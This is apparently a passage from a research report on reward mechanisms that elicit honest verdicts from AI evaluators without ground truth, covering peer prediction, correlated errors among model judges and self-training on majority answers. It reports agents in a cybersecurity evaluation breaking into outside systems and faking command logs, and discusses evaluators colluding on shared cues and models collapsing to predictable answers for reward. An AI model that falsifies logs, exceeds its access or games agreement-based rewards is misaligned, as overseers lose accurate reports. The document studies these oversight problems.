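Lying therefore costs $\Lambda$ times the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs. It can also bring a gain, because the reward then subtracts the wrong utility. For instance, an agent that likes a task could claim to dislike it, and the reward would compensate it for a cost it doesn't bear. With finitely many types and actions, this gain has some maximum $M$. If $\delta$ is the smallest squared distance between any two types' beliefs, a lie costs at least $\Lambda\delta$, so honesty is best whenever

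$$\Lambda\ge\frac{M}{\delta}$$

The infinite penalty takes care of obedience.

The general formula can be a problem for the ministry because it can require the designer to know the true state of the world to calculate the reward. An agent's utility can depend on that state, and so can the permitted actions, because agents may learn more after reporting. The problem doesn't arise if the agents' preferences and instructions depend only on reports and actions, as in the example that Bergemann and colleagues work through.

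### Two agents and two states

In the example, the state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents have type H. If it is 0, one agent, chosen uniformly at random, has type L and the other has type H. The human wants both agents to take action 1 when the state is 1 and action 0 when it is 0. Each agent prefers action 1 regardless, so without rewards the human gets the right actions half the time.

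An agent of type H gives probability 2/3 to its peer also being H and 1/3 to its being L. An agent of type L is certain that its peer is H. The quadratic rule gives these scores, before multiplication by $\Lambda$:

| | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If its peer is honest, an agent of type H expects 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L, while an agent of type L expects 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. Honesty is better by 2/9 for both types, which is the squared distance between their beliefs. The designer tells both agents to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise, so the human always gets the right actions.

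Both types in this example want the same thing, so neither gains when the reward subtracts the other's utility, and $M$ is zero. Any positive $\Lambda$ is therefore enough, although the theorem in general depends on large rewards.

### How large the rewards must be

Suppose an evaluator in the running example could gain 1 by misreporting its signal, perhaps because it prefers one verdict. The table shows the smallest $\Lambda$ that deters this misreporting.

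| Accuracy of signals | Probability that peer sees High, after seeing High | The same, after seeing Low | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.878 | 0.346 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 0.661 | 0.553 | 42 |
| 55% | 0.533 | 0.527 | about 12,000 |
| 51% | 0.5061 | 0.5059 | about 7.6 million |

Halving the difference between the beliefs quadruples the scale needed. The needed scale is smallest when evaluators can predict one another perfectly, whatever the reason. If they all based their signals on file length, a $\Lambda$ of 0.5 would be enough.

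Scaling up the reward cannot separate two types that have identical beliefs about their peers. In the running example, an evaluator with a prior of 0.8 that sees Low and an evaluator with a prior of 0.42 that sees High both assign probability 0.553 to their peer seeing High. If evaluators cannot infer anything about each other's priors from their own, the ministry cannot use this reward to tell these two types apart.

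The theorem assumes that such cases don't occur, and that no two types differ only in their goals. But a deceptive model and an honest one given the same files may well predict the same reports from their peers. They would be easier to separate if deceptive models predicted more deception from others, much as people who exaggerate their tax deductions think the practice is more common than other people do. There is no guarantee, however, that models generalise from their own behaviour in this way.

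### What the designer must know

Unlike Qiu and colleagues, who rely on an expert model, Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows the beliefs that go with each type. The agents don't need a common prior, so the ministry could list evaluators with priors of 0.8 and 0.9 as separate types, but it would have to list every type.

Suppose it lists only the two types with a prior of 0.8, and an evaluator with a prior of 0.9 sees Low. That evaluator does better to report High, as it would under the original peer-prediction payments, and expects to gain about 0.0046$\Lambda$ from the lie. Raising $\Lambda$ increases this gain, so unlimited rewards magnify the effect of the designer's mistakes about beliefs as well as the incentive to be honest.

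Larger rewards and penalties may also fail to create stronger incentives. Some common training methods rescale the rewards in each batch, so multiplying all of them by 1,000 changes nothing. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, agree that an AI provider can choose the scale of penalties in a way an employer cannot, but add that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions.

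Gans and Holden's main results concern evidence, which matters for the obedience half of the theorem. If an agent can erase the evidence of a violation and still gain overall, no penalty, however large, deters every type of agent. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and some developed ways to make a command log show actions they had not taken. The evidence of the main violation survived in that case, and Gans and Holden attribute the violation to the small penalty and a scoring method fixed in advance. The peer reward relies on the designer always seeing what the agents did. If the ministry instructed evaluators to read every file, it would need a reliable record that they had.

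### Other equilibria

The theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but the example also has other equilibria. Suppose the first agent reports H and the second reports L, whatever their types. The first earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching to L. The second earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching to H. Neither gains by changing its report, so this is an uninformative equilibrium. The designer always tells both agents to take action 0, and the human gets the right actions half the time, the same as without the mechanism.

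In the original peer-prediction method, all evaluators agreed in the uninformative equilibria, because seeing High made an evaluator more confident that its peer had seen High. In this example, an agent of type L is more confident than an agent of type H that its peer is type H, so agents gain by disagreeing.

Honest agents score 2/3 each on average. In the equilibrium with fixed reports, the average is only 5/9, although the agent that always reports L scores higher than it would under honesty. In another equilibrium, each agent ignores its type and reports H with probability 5/6, and the average score is 2/3, the same as under honesty. If the agents could commit to always reporting H, they would score 7/9 each, but this is not an equilibrium because either could do better by switching to L. Raising $\Lambda$ multiplies all these scores by the same factor, so it cannot make honesty more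 attractive relative to the alternatives.

Training could settle on one of the bad equilibria. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents learning independently in coordination games ended up in suboptimal equilibria. The equilibrium with fixed reports would be hard to leave through small changes in strategy. The second agent does best to say L as long as the first says H more than five-sixths of the time, and the first does best to say H unless the second says H more than five-sixths of the time.

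Bergemann and colleagues do not claim to rule out such outcomes. They describe "robust full implementation", which would require every equilibrium to produce the desired behaviour, as important and leave it for future work.

### A precedent from auctions

Bergemann and colleagues compare their result to one that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean published in 1988. Bidders in an auction usually keep some profit because the seller doesn't know how much they value the item. Crémer and McLean proved that if bidders' valuations are correlated in the right way, the seller can take all of that profit.

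The seller does it with side bets. Suppose a bidder with a low valuation thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other bidder's valuation is also low, while a bidder with a high valuation thinks that chance is 1/3. Anyone who reports a low valuation must accept a bet that pays $1 if the other bidder also reports low and costs $2 if the other reports high. On average, a bidder whose valuation really is low breaks even on the bet, while a bidder with a high valuation who reports low loses $1. The seller can raise the stakes until this loss exceeds anything a bidder could gain by pretending.

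Sellers don't run auctions like this, and economists have offered several reasons. Bidders dislike risk and cannot pay unlimited losses. The stakes become very large when beliefs are nearly alike. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 2/3 and 1/3, a bet that cost the pretender $1 on average would need stakes of about $25. The seller must also know exactly what each bidder believes. Finally, bidders with different valuations may believe the same things about their rivals, and bidders may collude.

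The limit on losses is the objection that most clearly doesn't apply to AI agents, since they have no money to lose and cannot decline to take part. The condition on beliefs is also weaker, because rewards cost the developer nothing. Crémer and McLean's seller wants to leave honest bidders no profit, so each bet must be fair to the type it is meant for and unfavourable to all the others. That is impossible if one type's beliefs are a mixture of other types' beliefs, as when one type assigns an event a probability of 0.5 and two others assign it 0.4 and 0.6. An AI developer doesn't mind if some honest types earn more than others, so it only needs different types to have different beliefs.

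The objections about knowledge, identical beliefs and collusion apply to AI agents as much as to bidders. Bergemann and colleagues present the theorem as a benchmark that shows why scoring agents against one another can work, and suggest it might motivate mechanisms that depend less on the details of beliefs. They say nobody knows whether today's agents have sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs, but that future systems might reason more strategically than people. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but the ministry still has no mechanism it could use, because it would have to find out what each possible evaluator expects of the others.

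### Responses from other researchers

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026) summarises a magazine article about the approach. In it, Morris argued that AI agents understand very well what other AI agents can achieve, which could make cross-checking practical. Helen Qu, a researcher at the Flatiron Institute, was not convinced that incentives would influence models in this way. Morris agreed that AI systems lack rationality, calling them "just algorithms at work", but argued that people might predict and control them better by modelling them as if they had it. Qu would use such mechanisms as one layer of defence alongside interpretability, regulation and training.

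The training experiments with peer-prediction rewards suggest that models respond to incentives to some extent. For the theorem to hold, though, an agent must also use accurate beliefs about its peers to weigh a small expected loss against a private gain, and must do so for every lie available to it.

Other economists have focused on how rules change over time. Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, calls the paper an excellent foundation, but objects that its designer has fixed beliefs and sets the rules once, whereas an institution can revise its rules when conditions change. Kiesling's own model is an electricity market in which devices such as water heaters bid every few minutes and the resulting price corrects any excess demand. That market enforces a physical limit, the capacity of the local grid. The ministry has no comparable measurement to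 show when its evaluators have drifted from the truth.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, calls the paper the closest benchmark for his work and extends the approach to agents that act repeatedly. What an agent reports or does can then affect which permissions and tasks it receives later, which gives the designer another way to reward good behaviour. It also gives agents reasons to influence one another's prospects, even when their immediate payoffs are separate. An evaluator that expected to compete with a peer for future work might care how its report affected the peer's score. The theorem allows for this motive only if the designer has included it in the agent's type.

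The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the programme that helped fund the paper, lists several of these difficulties as open problems. One is how well proposals hold up under different modelling assumptions. Another is which equilibrium concept suits agents that can credibly commit to a strategy, perhaps by sharing part of their code. Such agents could keep the agreement to always report H, which ordinary agents in the example would be tempted to break. The agenda also calls for a precise definition of the independence between models that many safety proposals assume.

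## When AI judges make the same mistakes

When evaluators share a cue such as the length of a file, they can earn more by reporting the cue than by reporting what they concluded. Suppose half of the ministry's files are long and half are short, and length has nothing to do with whether a reform did good. Two evaluators that report High for every long file and Low for every short one each earn 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's many-task payment, just as they would by reporting whether a reform was in a city or a village. Other payments have the same weakness:

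| Payment | Both report honestly | Both report length |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.58 | 1 |
| Original peer prediction, logarithmic rule | −0.658 | −0.609 |
| Many-task payment | 0.051 | 0.5 |
| Shannon mutual information | 0.0059 | 0.693 |
| Determinant, before squaring | 0.0256 | 0.25 |

Under the Bayesian truth serum with $\alpha = 1$, the judges as a group gain only by having less to read, as with other forms of collusion.

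The data-processing inequality does not rule out these gains, because length, like a copied reference number, is part of what the evaluators saw. Length predicts a peer's report far better when the peer is also reporting length.

Honesty and reporting length are both equilibria, because an evaluator gains nothing by switching alone. If its peer is honest, reporting length earns 0 instead of 0.051, and if its peer reports length, honesty earns 0 instead of 0.5. But honesty is much more fragile. If the ministry picks each evaluator's peer at random from a large group, honesty is the best response only while fewer than about 8 percent of the group report length. Above about 12 percent, an evaluator does best to ignore its own conclusion and report length every time.

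Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) turned this into a general objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is peer grading, where students can see the length, formatting and grammar of one another's essays at a glance. They consider any mechanism that uses only the participants' reports and doesn't need to know how the participants' signals are distributed.

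The proof swaps two signals. Suppose graders can observe two features of an essay, and the mechanism pays at least as well when everyone reports the first as when everyone reports the second. If the second is the essay's quality and the first is irrelevant, graders earn no more by all reporting quality honestly. The mechanism cannot correct for this, because the reports don't show which feature is quality. If quality also takes effort to judge, every grader can be strictly better off when all of them report an irrelevant feature with the same statistics as the quality signal, since they earn the same pay for no work.

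The theorem shows that such settings exist for every mechanism of this kind, but not how common they are. For AI evaluators, their frequency depends on how much the evaluators share besides the truth.

### How alike models' errors are

AI evaluators could rely on the same cue without agreeing on it in advance or learning to coordinate. If training has led several models to treat a long, well-written file as evidence of success, each will honestly rate such a file High. The group could then be past the 12 percent threshold from the start.

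In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

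Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. But tempting options don't explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

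$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree 82 percent of the time. If they actually agree 91 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities models give each answer. When 130 models were each compared only with similarly accurate models from other developers, similarity rose with accuracy.

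Similarity also affected how models judged one another. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

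Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated shared errors into a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

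The panel's majority vote was right on 72 percent of the 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9 percent of those. On two other datasets, the panel fell 14 and 8 percentage points short of independent judges and did worse than its best single member. Established methods for weighting votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

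Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and those people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared errors may come from judges reading an ambiguous sentence the same way. But by the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five older open-weight models, each with two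 different prompts, were right only 63 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adjusting for how difficult the pairs were for the open-weight models hardly changed the correlation among the three newer models.

Adding judges may not help when the same plausible but wrong answers persuade all of them, as Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

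All these researchers used questions with known or agreed answers. Nobody can measure how correlated models' errors would be on the twenty-year effects of a school reform, but the running example shows what a given correlation would do to the payments. Suppose each evaluator is still right 70 percent of the time, but their errors have correlation $\rho$ whether a reform was good or bad. Two evaluators then match on the same reform with probability $0.58+0.42\rho$, and on unrelated reforms as often as before. The many-task payment becomes

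$$0.051+0.42\rho$$

At a correlation of 0.56, each evaluator earns 0.286, and more than four-fifths of that comes from shared errors. An evaluator that was right 90 percent of the time but made errors unrelated to its peer's would earn only 0.102. If the ministry trained models on this payment, or kept the best-paid ones, it would favour the less accurate evaluators.

The ministry originally planned to ask many evaluators and look at the share of High signals. With errors this correlated, any number of evaluators would provide less information than two independent ones.

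### Choosing unlike models

An obvious remedy is to use models that make different mistakes, but choosing models from different companies is not enough. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Giving the same models different prompts made no measurable difference on that benchmark either.

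Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3 percent without the others. On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of responses, the frontier models were less accurate and the mixed group did best, with 71.3 percent.

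The ministry would have to choose the mix of judges itself, because the payments favor judges that make the same mistakes. In a group whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, the judges earn 0.286 from one another, while an equally accurate newcomer whose errors are unrelated to theirs earns 0.051. The ministry could pay only for matches between a frontier model and an open-weight one. If their errors had a correlation of 0.07 on the ministry's question too, each would earn 0.081, and more than a third of that would still come from shared errors.

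### Removing a cue that the ministry knows about

If the ministry knows that evaluators may respond to length, it can compare only files of similar length. It still pays for a match on the same reform, but now deducts for matches between different reforms whose files are equally long. Evaluators that report length also match every time on those different reforms, so they earn 0. Honest evaluators still earn 0.051.

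This amounts to paying for *conditioned mutual information*, which measures how much two reports $X$ and $Y$ reveal about each other to someone who already knows a third variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,I(X;Y\mid Z=z)$$

The ministry sorts the files into groups by $Z$, calculates the mutual information within each group and takes the weighted average. If $Z$ is length, the score for evaluators that report length drops from 0.693 to 0, and the score for honest ones stays at 0.0059.

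Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use this idea to reply to Gao and colleagues. They assume that better-informed people know what less-informed people believe. In their example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, while someone who knows that the answer is Maine can predict that most people will say Florida. Their mechanism asks participants for their own answer and, optionally, for the answers that a less careful person would give. It pays separately for each level of information, counting only what that level adds to the levels that take less effort.

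In the essay-grading example, a grader can assess only the essay's length, its length and writing, or its length, writing and content. Good content usually comes with good writing, and graders agree much more about writing than about content. The table shows how much information a grader shares with a peer.

| What the grader does | Peer's view of length | Peer's view of writing, given length | Peer's view of quality, given both | Total |
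|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Also assesses writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Also judges quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

A payment based on the total would give a grader only about 1 percent more for judging quality, but judging quality nearly triples the amount in the third column, so the designer can put most of the money there. Suppose the most efficient graders need 2 units of effort to get as far as the writing and 5 to get as far as the quality. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the cheapest suitable payment multiplies the quality column by about 424, the writing column by about 0.56 and the length column by almost nothing. Graders who judge the quality then earn about 5, enough to cover their effort, while those who stop at the writing earn about 1.9, too little to cover theirs.

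This does not contradict the theorem, because the mechanism now uses extra information about which signals take little effort to produce. The designer must know the order of the levels or learn it from a large number of tasks. This approach may not suit AI evaluators. If a model and its peers all make the same mistake even in their most careful readings of a file, the mistake is part of the top-level signal, which the mechanism rewards at the highest rate.

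*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies conditioning to annotators who paste in answers from a language model. The organiser has a model answer the same questions and uses its answers as $Z$. An annotator gains when their answer matches another annotator's on the same question, and loses when it matches the other annotator's answer to a different question that the model answered the same way. Annotators who only copy a model should earn close to nothing.

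The researchers tested this on real human labels, replacing some annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. In a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, conditioning raised the chance that a randomly chosen human outscored a randomly chosen cheat from 70 to 85 percent. In three datasets of offensive or toxic comments, it added only 1 or 2 percentage points.

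The strongest theoretical guarantee requires that $Z$ account for almost all of the correlation between copied answers, but copied answers remained correlated even when two annotators copied separate answers from one model and the organiser used a third answer from the same model. Zhang and colleagues prove that any remaining correlation can make some form of cheating worthwhile. A weaker condition requires that, once $Z$ is known, human answers are more closely related to each other than copied ones are. This generally held when the organiser used the same model as the cheats. It protects against simple copying and guessing, but not against annotators who do the work and then blend their conclusions with a model's.

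When honest signals are weak, even a small correlation left after conditioning can make honesty the less rewarding strategy. Suppose the ministry can't observe the feature that evaluators respond to, but can guess it correctly for 90 percent of files. After conditioning on that guess, evaluators that report the feature would still earn 0.18, more than three times the 0.051 they would earn by reporting honestly. Honest reporting would earn more only if the ministry guessed correctly for more than 97 percent of files.

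Zhang and colleagues also designed the method for tasks that treat human judgment as the standard and model answers as contamination. When every evaluator is a model, another model's verdict reflects both the errors and the knowledge they share. For example, if evaluators were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, conditioning on a third evaluator's verdict would cut their score for honest reporting from 0.205 to 0.096, even though there would be no shared cue to remove.

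### Correcting a noisy substitute for the truth

Surrogate scoring rules take a different approach. They score a forecast against an imperfect substitute for the truth and then correct for the substitute's known error rates. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with the case in which the designer knows those rates. Let $e_G$ be the probability that the substitute says Low when the reform was good, and $e_B$ the probability that it says High when the reform was bad. If $S_G$ and $S_B$ are the scores that a proper scoring rule would give the forecast in each case, then the evaluator earns

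$$\frac{(1-e_B)\,S_G-e_G\,S_B}{1-e_G-e_B}\ \text{ after High,}\qquad \frac{(1-e_G)\,S_B-e_B\,S_G}{1-e_G-e_B}\ \text{ after Low}$$

Suppose the substitute is wrong 30 percent of the time, whether the reform is good or bad, and an evaluator puts the probability that the reform is good at 0.9. Under a quadratic rule, the evaluator would score 0.99 if the reform was good and 0.19 if it was bad. The surrogate rule gives a score of 1.59 when the substitute is High and −0.41 when it is Low. If the reform was good, this averages 0.7 × 1.59 − 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.99, the same score the evaluator would have received if the ministry had known the truth. The same calculation gives 0.19 if the reform was bad. The correction is impossible when the two error rates add up to 1, as they do for file length (0.5 and 0.5), because the substitute is then unrelated to the truth.

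The ministry could use a measured outcome, such as employment, in place of well-being, but it would need to know how often employment rises after reforms that leave people worse off. A wrong estimate gives evaluators an incentive to misreport their beliefs. If the ministry assumed error rates of 0.3 when they were really 0.4, an evaluator that was certain the reform did good would earn most by reporting a probability of 0.75 instead of 1.

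*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses other participants' reports as the substitute for the true answers and estimates the error rates of those reports from many tasks. The designer also needs to know whether more than half of the true answers are "yes". With enough tasks and participants, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each participant treats all tasks alike. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, the resulting scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than the scores from other peer-prediction methods did.

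These results assume that participants' signals are independent given the truth. Liu and colleagues say that if participants have "side information" on which to coordinate, no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts without access to the truth. The estimates of error rates would fail in the case that worries the ministry. If all its evaluators based their reports on the length of the file, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rates as zero. It would then score every forecast by how well it predicted the file's length.

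### What a spot check could be

The methods above can all reward a shared error. Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks, in which the organiser obtains a trusted assessment of a random share of the items and rewards participants for agreeing with it. For the remaining items, the organiser can use a peer-prediction payment or pay a fixed amount.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, fixed pay needs no more checks than any of the peer-prediction mechanisms they knew of that don't require knowledge of the signals' distribution. With fixed pay, the checks only have to make careful work worthwhile for one participant, whereas with peer prediction they also have to outweigh what participants can earn by all reporting the same cue.

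In the running example, suppose the ministry could check verdicts against the truth and rewarded checked verdicts with the many-task payment, using the truth in place of a peer's report. A checked verdict would earn 0.128 on average if it was honest and 0 if it was based on length. If the effort of reading a file were equivalent to losing 0.01 in payment, and the ministry paid a fixed amount for unchecked verdicts, it would have to check about 8 percent of verdicts to make honest work worthwhile. If it used the peer payment for unchecked verdicts instead, it would have to check about 80 percent before honesty paid better than everyone reporting length. Larger rewards for checked verdicts would lower both figures.

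Spot checks require a trusted assessment to compare verdicts with. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that these checks are expensive and sometimes impossible, for instance when a question depends on someone's personal experience. In the work by Gao and colleagues, however, the trusted assessment can be an expert's noisy judgment, such as a teaching assistant's grade, instead of the measured outcome. That judgment must be unbiased and more closely related to careful verdicts than to the cue.

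The ministry could therefore ask a panel of historians and economists to spend months on a few reforms. But it could not verify that the panel was unbiased, and even a small bias would spoil the checks. Suppose the panel judged some share of the reforms by file length and was right 90 percent of the time on the rest. If that share exceeded 17 percent, evaluators that reported length would do better in the checks than honest ones.

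It could also check verdicts against measured outcomes such as employment, but an evaluator might then learn to judge reforms only by their effect on employment. Checking whether an assessment correctly reports the evidence in the file would be easier still. That would catch evaluators that had not read the file, but not those that read it and drew the wrong conclusion.

The ministry could also alter the files. It could double a file's length without adding evidence and see whether the verdict changed, or reverse the findings of a follow-up study and see whether the verdict stayed the same. These tests don't require knowing the true outcome, and they directly check whether evaluators rely on shared cues. However, they detect only the cues the ministry thinks to vary, and only if evaluators can't recognise an altered file. An evaluator could pass every test and still share its peers' mistaken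 belief about which kinds of schooling improve people's lives.

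## AI systems that settle for agreement instead of truth

AI models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody rewards them for agreeing. Rewarding agreement can make this worse, because a model can then get more reward by becoming predictable than by becoming accurate. This has happened to single models trained on their own majority answers, and something similar has happened to pairs of agents assigned to check each other's work.

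### Training on the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, and each response earned 1 if it matched and 0 otherwise. This is close to output agreement, with copies of one model as the peers.

At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on three sets of competition problems as before training. When trained on two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell. By step 1,200, the model gave the answer 1, surrounded by meaningless text, to every problem. Its reward jumped as its accuracy collapsed, because a model that always gives the same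 answer always agrees with itself.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that only models specialised in mathematics improved under this reward. A general model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first, but after 500 training steps it collapsed toward a single output.

Even without such a collapse, training on the majority answer pushes the probability of a model's most likely answer toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves. Suppose one of the ministry's evaluators says High 62 percent of the time when asked repeatedly about the same file. High will then be the majority answer in about 92 percent of sets of 33 verdicts, so training will push the evaluator toward always saying High about that file, even if the reform failed.

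*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why accuracy improves even though some majority answers are wrong. Each training step adjusts the model using a batch of hundreds of problems. If the wrong majority answers have nothing in common, their effects on the model mostly cancel out, while the effects of the right ones add up. In one model's first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the step still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

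Errors with a common cause do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues showed this by flipping correct labels either at random or only for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. They then estimated how closely the direction of training matched the direction that correct labels would produce, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Random errors | Errors that depend on length |
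|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, the average training step points the same way as it would with correct labels but is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as large. Random errors in 30 percent of labels therefore slow learning, while a similar share of errors that depend on length moves the model slightly away from the correct answers.

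The ministry's evaluators are more likely to make errors of the second kind, for example by trusting long files. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect training on a model's own labels to do worst where misconceptions are widely shared. Even in mathematics, training on correct answers worked better than training on the model's majority answers. Before training, a vote among 64 of the model's answers was right on 74.7 percent of test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2 percent if the model had trained on majority answers and 84.5 percent if it had trained on correct ones.

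Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which the ministry doesn't have. Another was to train only on the one-third of problems on which the model's answers agreed most, which prevented a collapse for as long as they trained. The third was to take all the labels from the original model, so they couldn't drift during training. This was stable and worked about as well as updating the labels, although Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels gave a much weaker push toward correct answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a method using rephrased versions of the questions also kept accuracy stable, while accuracy fell sharply with plain majority voting. None of these methods would correct an error the original model makes consistently.

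### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reward a different kind of agreement. Their method looks for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from all the others. If $y_i$ is the label of item $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the rest of the labelled data, the score is

$$\alpha\sum_i \ln \Pr(y_i\mid x_i, D_{-i})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

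where $\alpha$ sets the weight on predictability.

Without the second term, giving every item the same label would score very well, since each label would be easy to predict from the rest. Qiu and colleagues' score removes this advantage by subtracting how predictable an answer already was. Wen and colleagues instead use simple consistency rules. Two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B cannot be better than A. When they dropped these rules, the method almost always gave every item the same label on comparisons of chatbot responses, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions.

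The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time, repairing any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that early mistakes can be corrected. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on external labels.

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
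|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People were right only about 60 percent of the time on the last task, so the method can bring out abilities that human labellers lack.

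Wen and colleagues also used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses with an untuned version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained a chat assistant on those labels. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so they may partly reflect preferences that the two models share.

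The method fails when the right answer depends on something the model doesn't already consider relevant. In one test, the poem that counted as better was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. This fits a theorem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which says that such methods succeed when the model's starting beliefs approximate the data well.

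The ministry could use the same consistency rule by asking which of two reforms did more good. This would stop evaluators from giving every pair the same verdict, but they could still choose the reform with the longer file every time without contradicting themselves. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found errors of this kind in several related methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When the task was to separate true political statements from false ones, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

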